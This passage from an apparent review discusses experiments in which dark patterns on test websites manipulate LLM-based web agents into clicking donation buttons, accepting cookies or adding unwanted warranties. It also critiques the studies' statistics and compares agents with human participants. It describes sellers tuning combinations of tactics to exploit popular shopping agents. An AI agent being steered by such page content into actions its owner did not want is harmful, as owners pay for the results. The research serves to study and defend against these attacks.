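Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of dark patterns in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*. They built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns they could switch on or off. Six agents carried out tasks on these sites, three times per scenario. A single dark pattern succeeded 41 percent of the time on average, ranging from 12 percent for the least affected agent to 72 percent for the most affected.

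| Dark patterns present | Scenarios | Runs per agent | Chance that at least one succeeds, if each has an independent 41% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 264 | 41% |
| 2 | 57 | 171 | 65% |
| 3 | 18 | 54 | 79% |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 88% |

The last column is calculated rather than measured. Ersoy and colleagues found that agents were more likely to fall for at least one pattern when more patterns were present, but that would happen even if the patterns didn't influence each other.

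Adding dark patterns also made agents worse at their tasks. For the three agents tested with several language models, average task success with GPT-4o fell from 68.5 percent on clean pages to 48.7 percent with one dark pattern. Across all six agents, success tended to fall further as the number of patterns rose. This makes the results on susceptibility harder to interpret, because an agent that gets stuck at a pop-up never reaches another pattern at checkout and would be counted as having avoided it.

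With four of the six agents, some patterns never worked alone but did work in combination with others. This could be a true interaction, but three runs per scenario are too few to tell. A pattern that works 30 percent of the time, whether alone or combined, has a 34 percent chance of failing in all three runs alone and a 66 percent chance of working at least once in three combined runs. About 23 percent of such patterns would therefore appear to work only in combination, even if combining them made no difference.

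The researchers' summary exaggerates these cases further. They reported relative changes, which are undefined when the starting rate is zero, so they used Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant, here 0.5 percent. If they added it to both rates, a rise from no successes in three runs to one becomes a rise from 0.5 to 33.8 percent, which is 68 times as high. With a constant of 1 percent, it would be only 34 times as high. A rise from one success to two is also one extra success, but it counts as only a doubling. Differences in percentage points would have avoided the problem, and more runs would have made a result of zero stronger evidence that the true rate is low. After 100 failures in 100 runs, the true rate is very probably below 3 percent.

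Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of two of these cases, about a tenth of the total. In one, an agent avoided a pop-up with shaming text when it appeared alone, but fell for it when two other obstacles were present. In the other, an agent ignored an advert asking for political donations until three pop-up windows appeared during the task. It then opened several windows at once and clicked "donate now" on the page behind them. A person would normally have to close the windows first, so this combination may have worked in a way it could not on people.

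Many of the patterns also had separate goals, such as adding a warranty to the basket and getting the agent to accept cookies. For those patterns, the experiment shows whether one trap makes another more effective, as in the Dresden experiment with newsfeeds and pop-ups. It doesn't show what happens when a default, a label and a popularity claim all promote the same plan.

### Agents as substitutes for people

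If AI agents reacted to combinations as people do, designers could test a screen on agents before any customer saw it. Two projects have compared agents with people, but both tested dark patterns one at a time, and their results disagree. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that dark patterns succeeded 31 percent of the time with people and 60 to 79 percent of the time with six agents. *SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) inserted dark patterns into 55 real websites and found almost no overall gap. Its 29 human participants avoided 67.5 percent of the patterns, and its five agents avoided 62 to 68 percent.

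The results differ even more for popularity claims, which succeeded with agents at least 60 percent of the time in the first project and less than 8 percent of the time in the second. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the claim promotes a free trial, and there is a clear button for declining. Cuvin and colleagues include visitor counts and doubtful reviews, which an agent can mistake for evidence about which product to buy. If results from agents in one experiment don't predict results from agents in another, they are a poor basis for predicting how people will respond.

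People and agents were more alike in which patterns they found hardest to avoid. In the experiment on real websites, both were most often influenced by hidden information, preselected options and trick wording. Agents could therefore plausibly be used for a first check of a single design. However, 29 young, mostly well-educated participants are too few to show that people and agents are equally susceptible, and the differences between pattern types varied across agents and people. Agents that saw only screenshots avoided 66 percent of pop-up adverts, compared with 86 percent for people and at least 93 percent for agents that also read the page's code.

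Agents are probably less reliable for testing combinations of tactics than single ones. Guo and colleagues caution that agents lack the emotions, fatigue and variable attention that affect people's choices. These factors are among the main reasons to expect tactics to reinforce or weaken each other. An agent that never tires can't show whether a fourth screen wears a customer down, even if it ranks each screen correctly alone. Before relying on agents to screen combinations, researchers would need to run the same factorial experiment on agents and people and compare the interactions, which none of these projects did.

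The results matter directly when an AI agent does the shopping, because its owner pays for any unwanted warranty it adds. Mistakes are easier to identify than in experiments on people because the experimenter writes the agent's instructions and can state the owner's budget and needs. But sellers can run the same cheap tests. A shop could try thousands of combinations of tactics on a popular agent and keep the one that sells most, even if no human customer would fall for it.

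Users can partly protect themselves through the instructions they give their agents. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the nudges lost nearly all their effect. Dark patterns were harder to counter. In a small test by Ersoy and colleagues, instructions that named a specific pattern and explained how to avoid it reduced susceptibility by about a third, but the pattern still worked 43 percent of the time.
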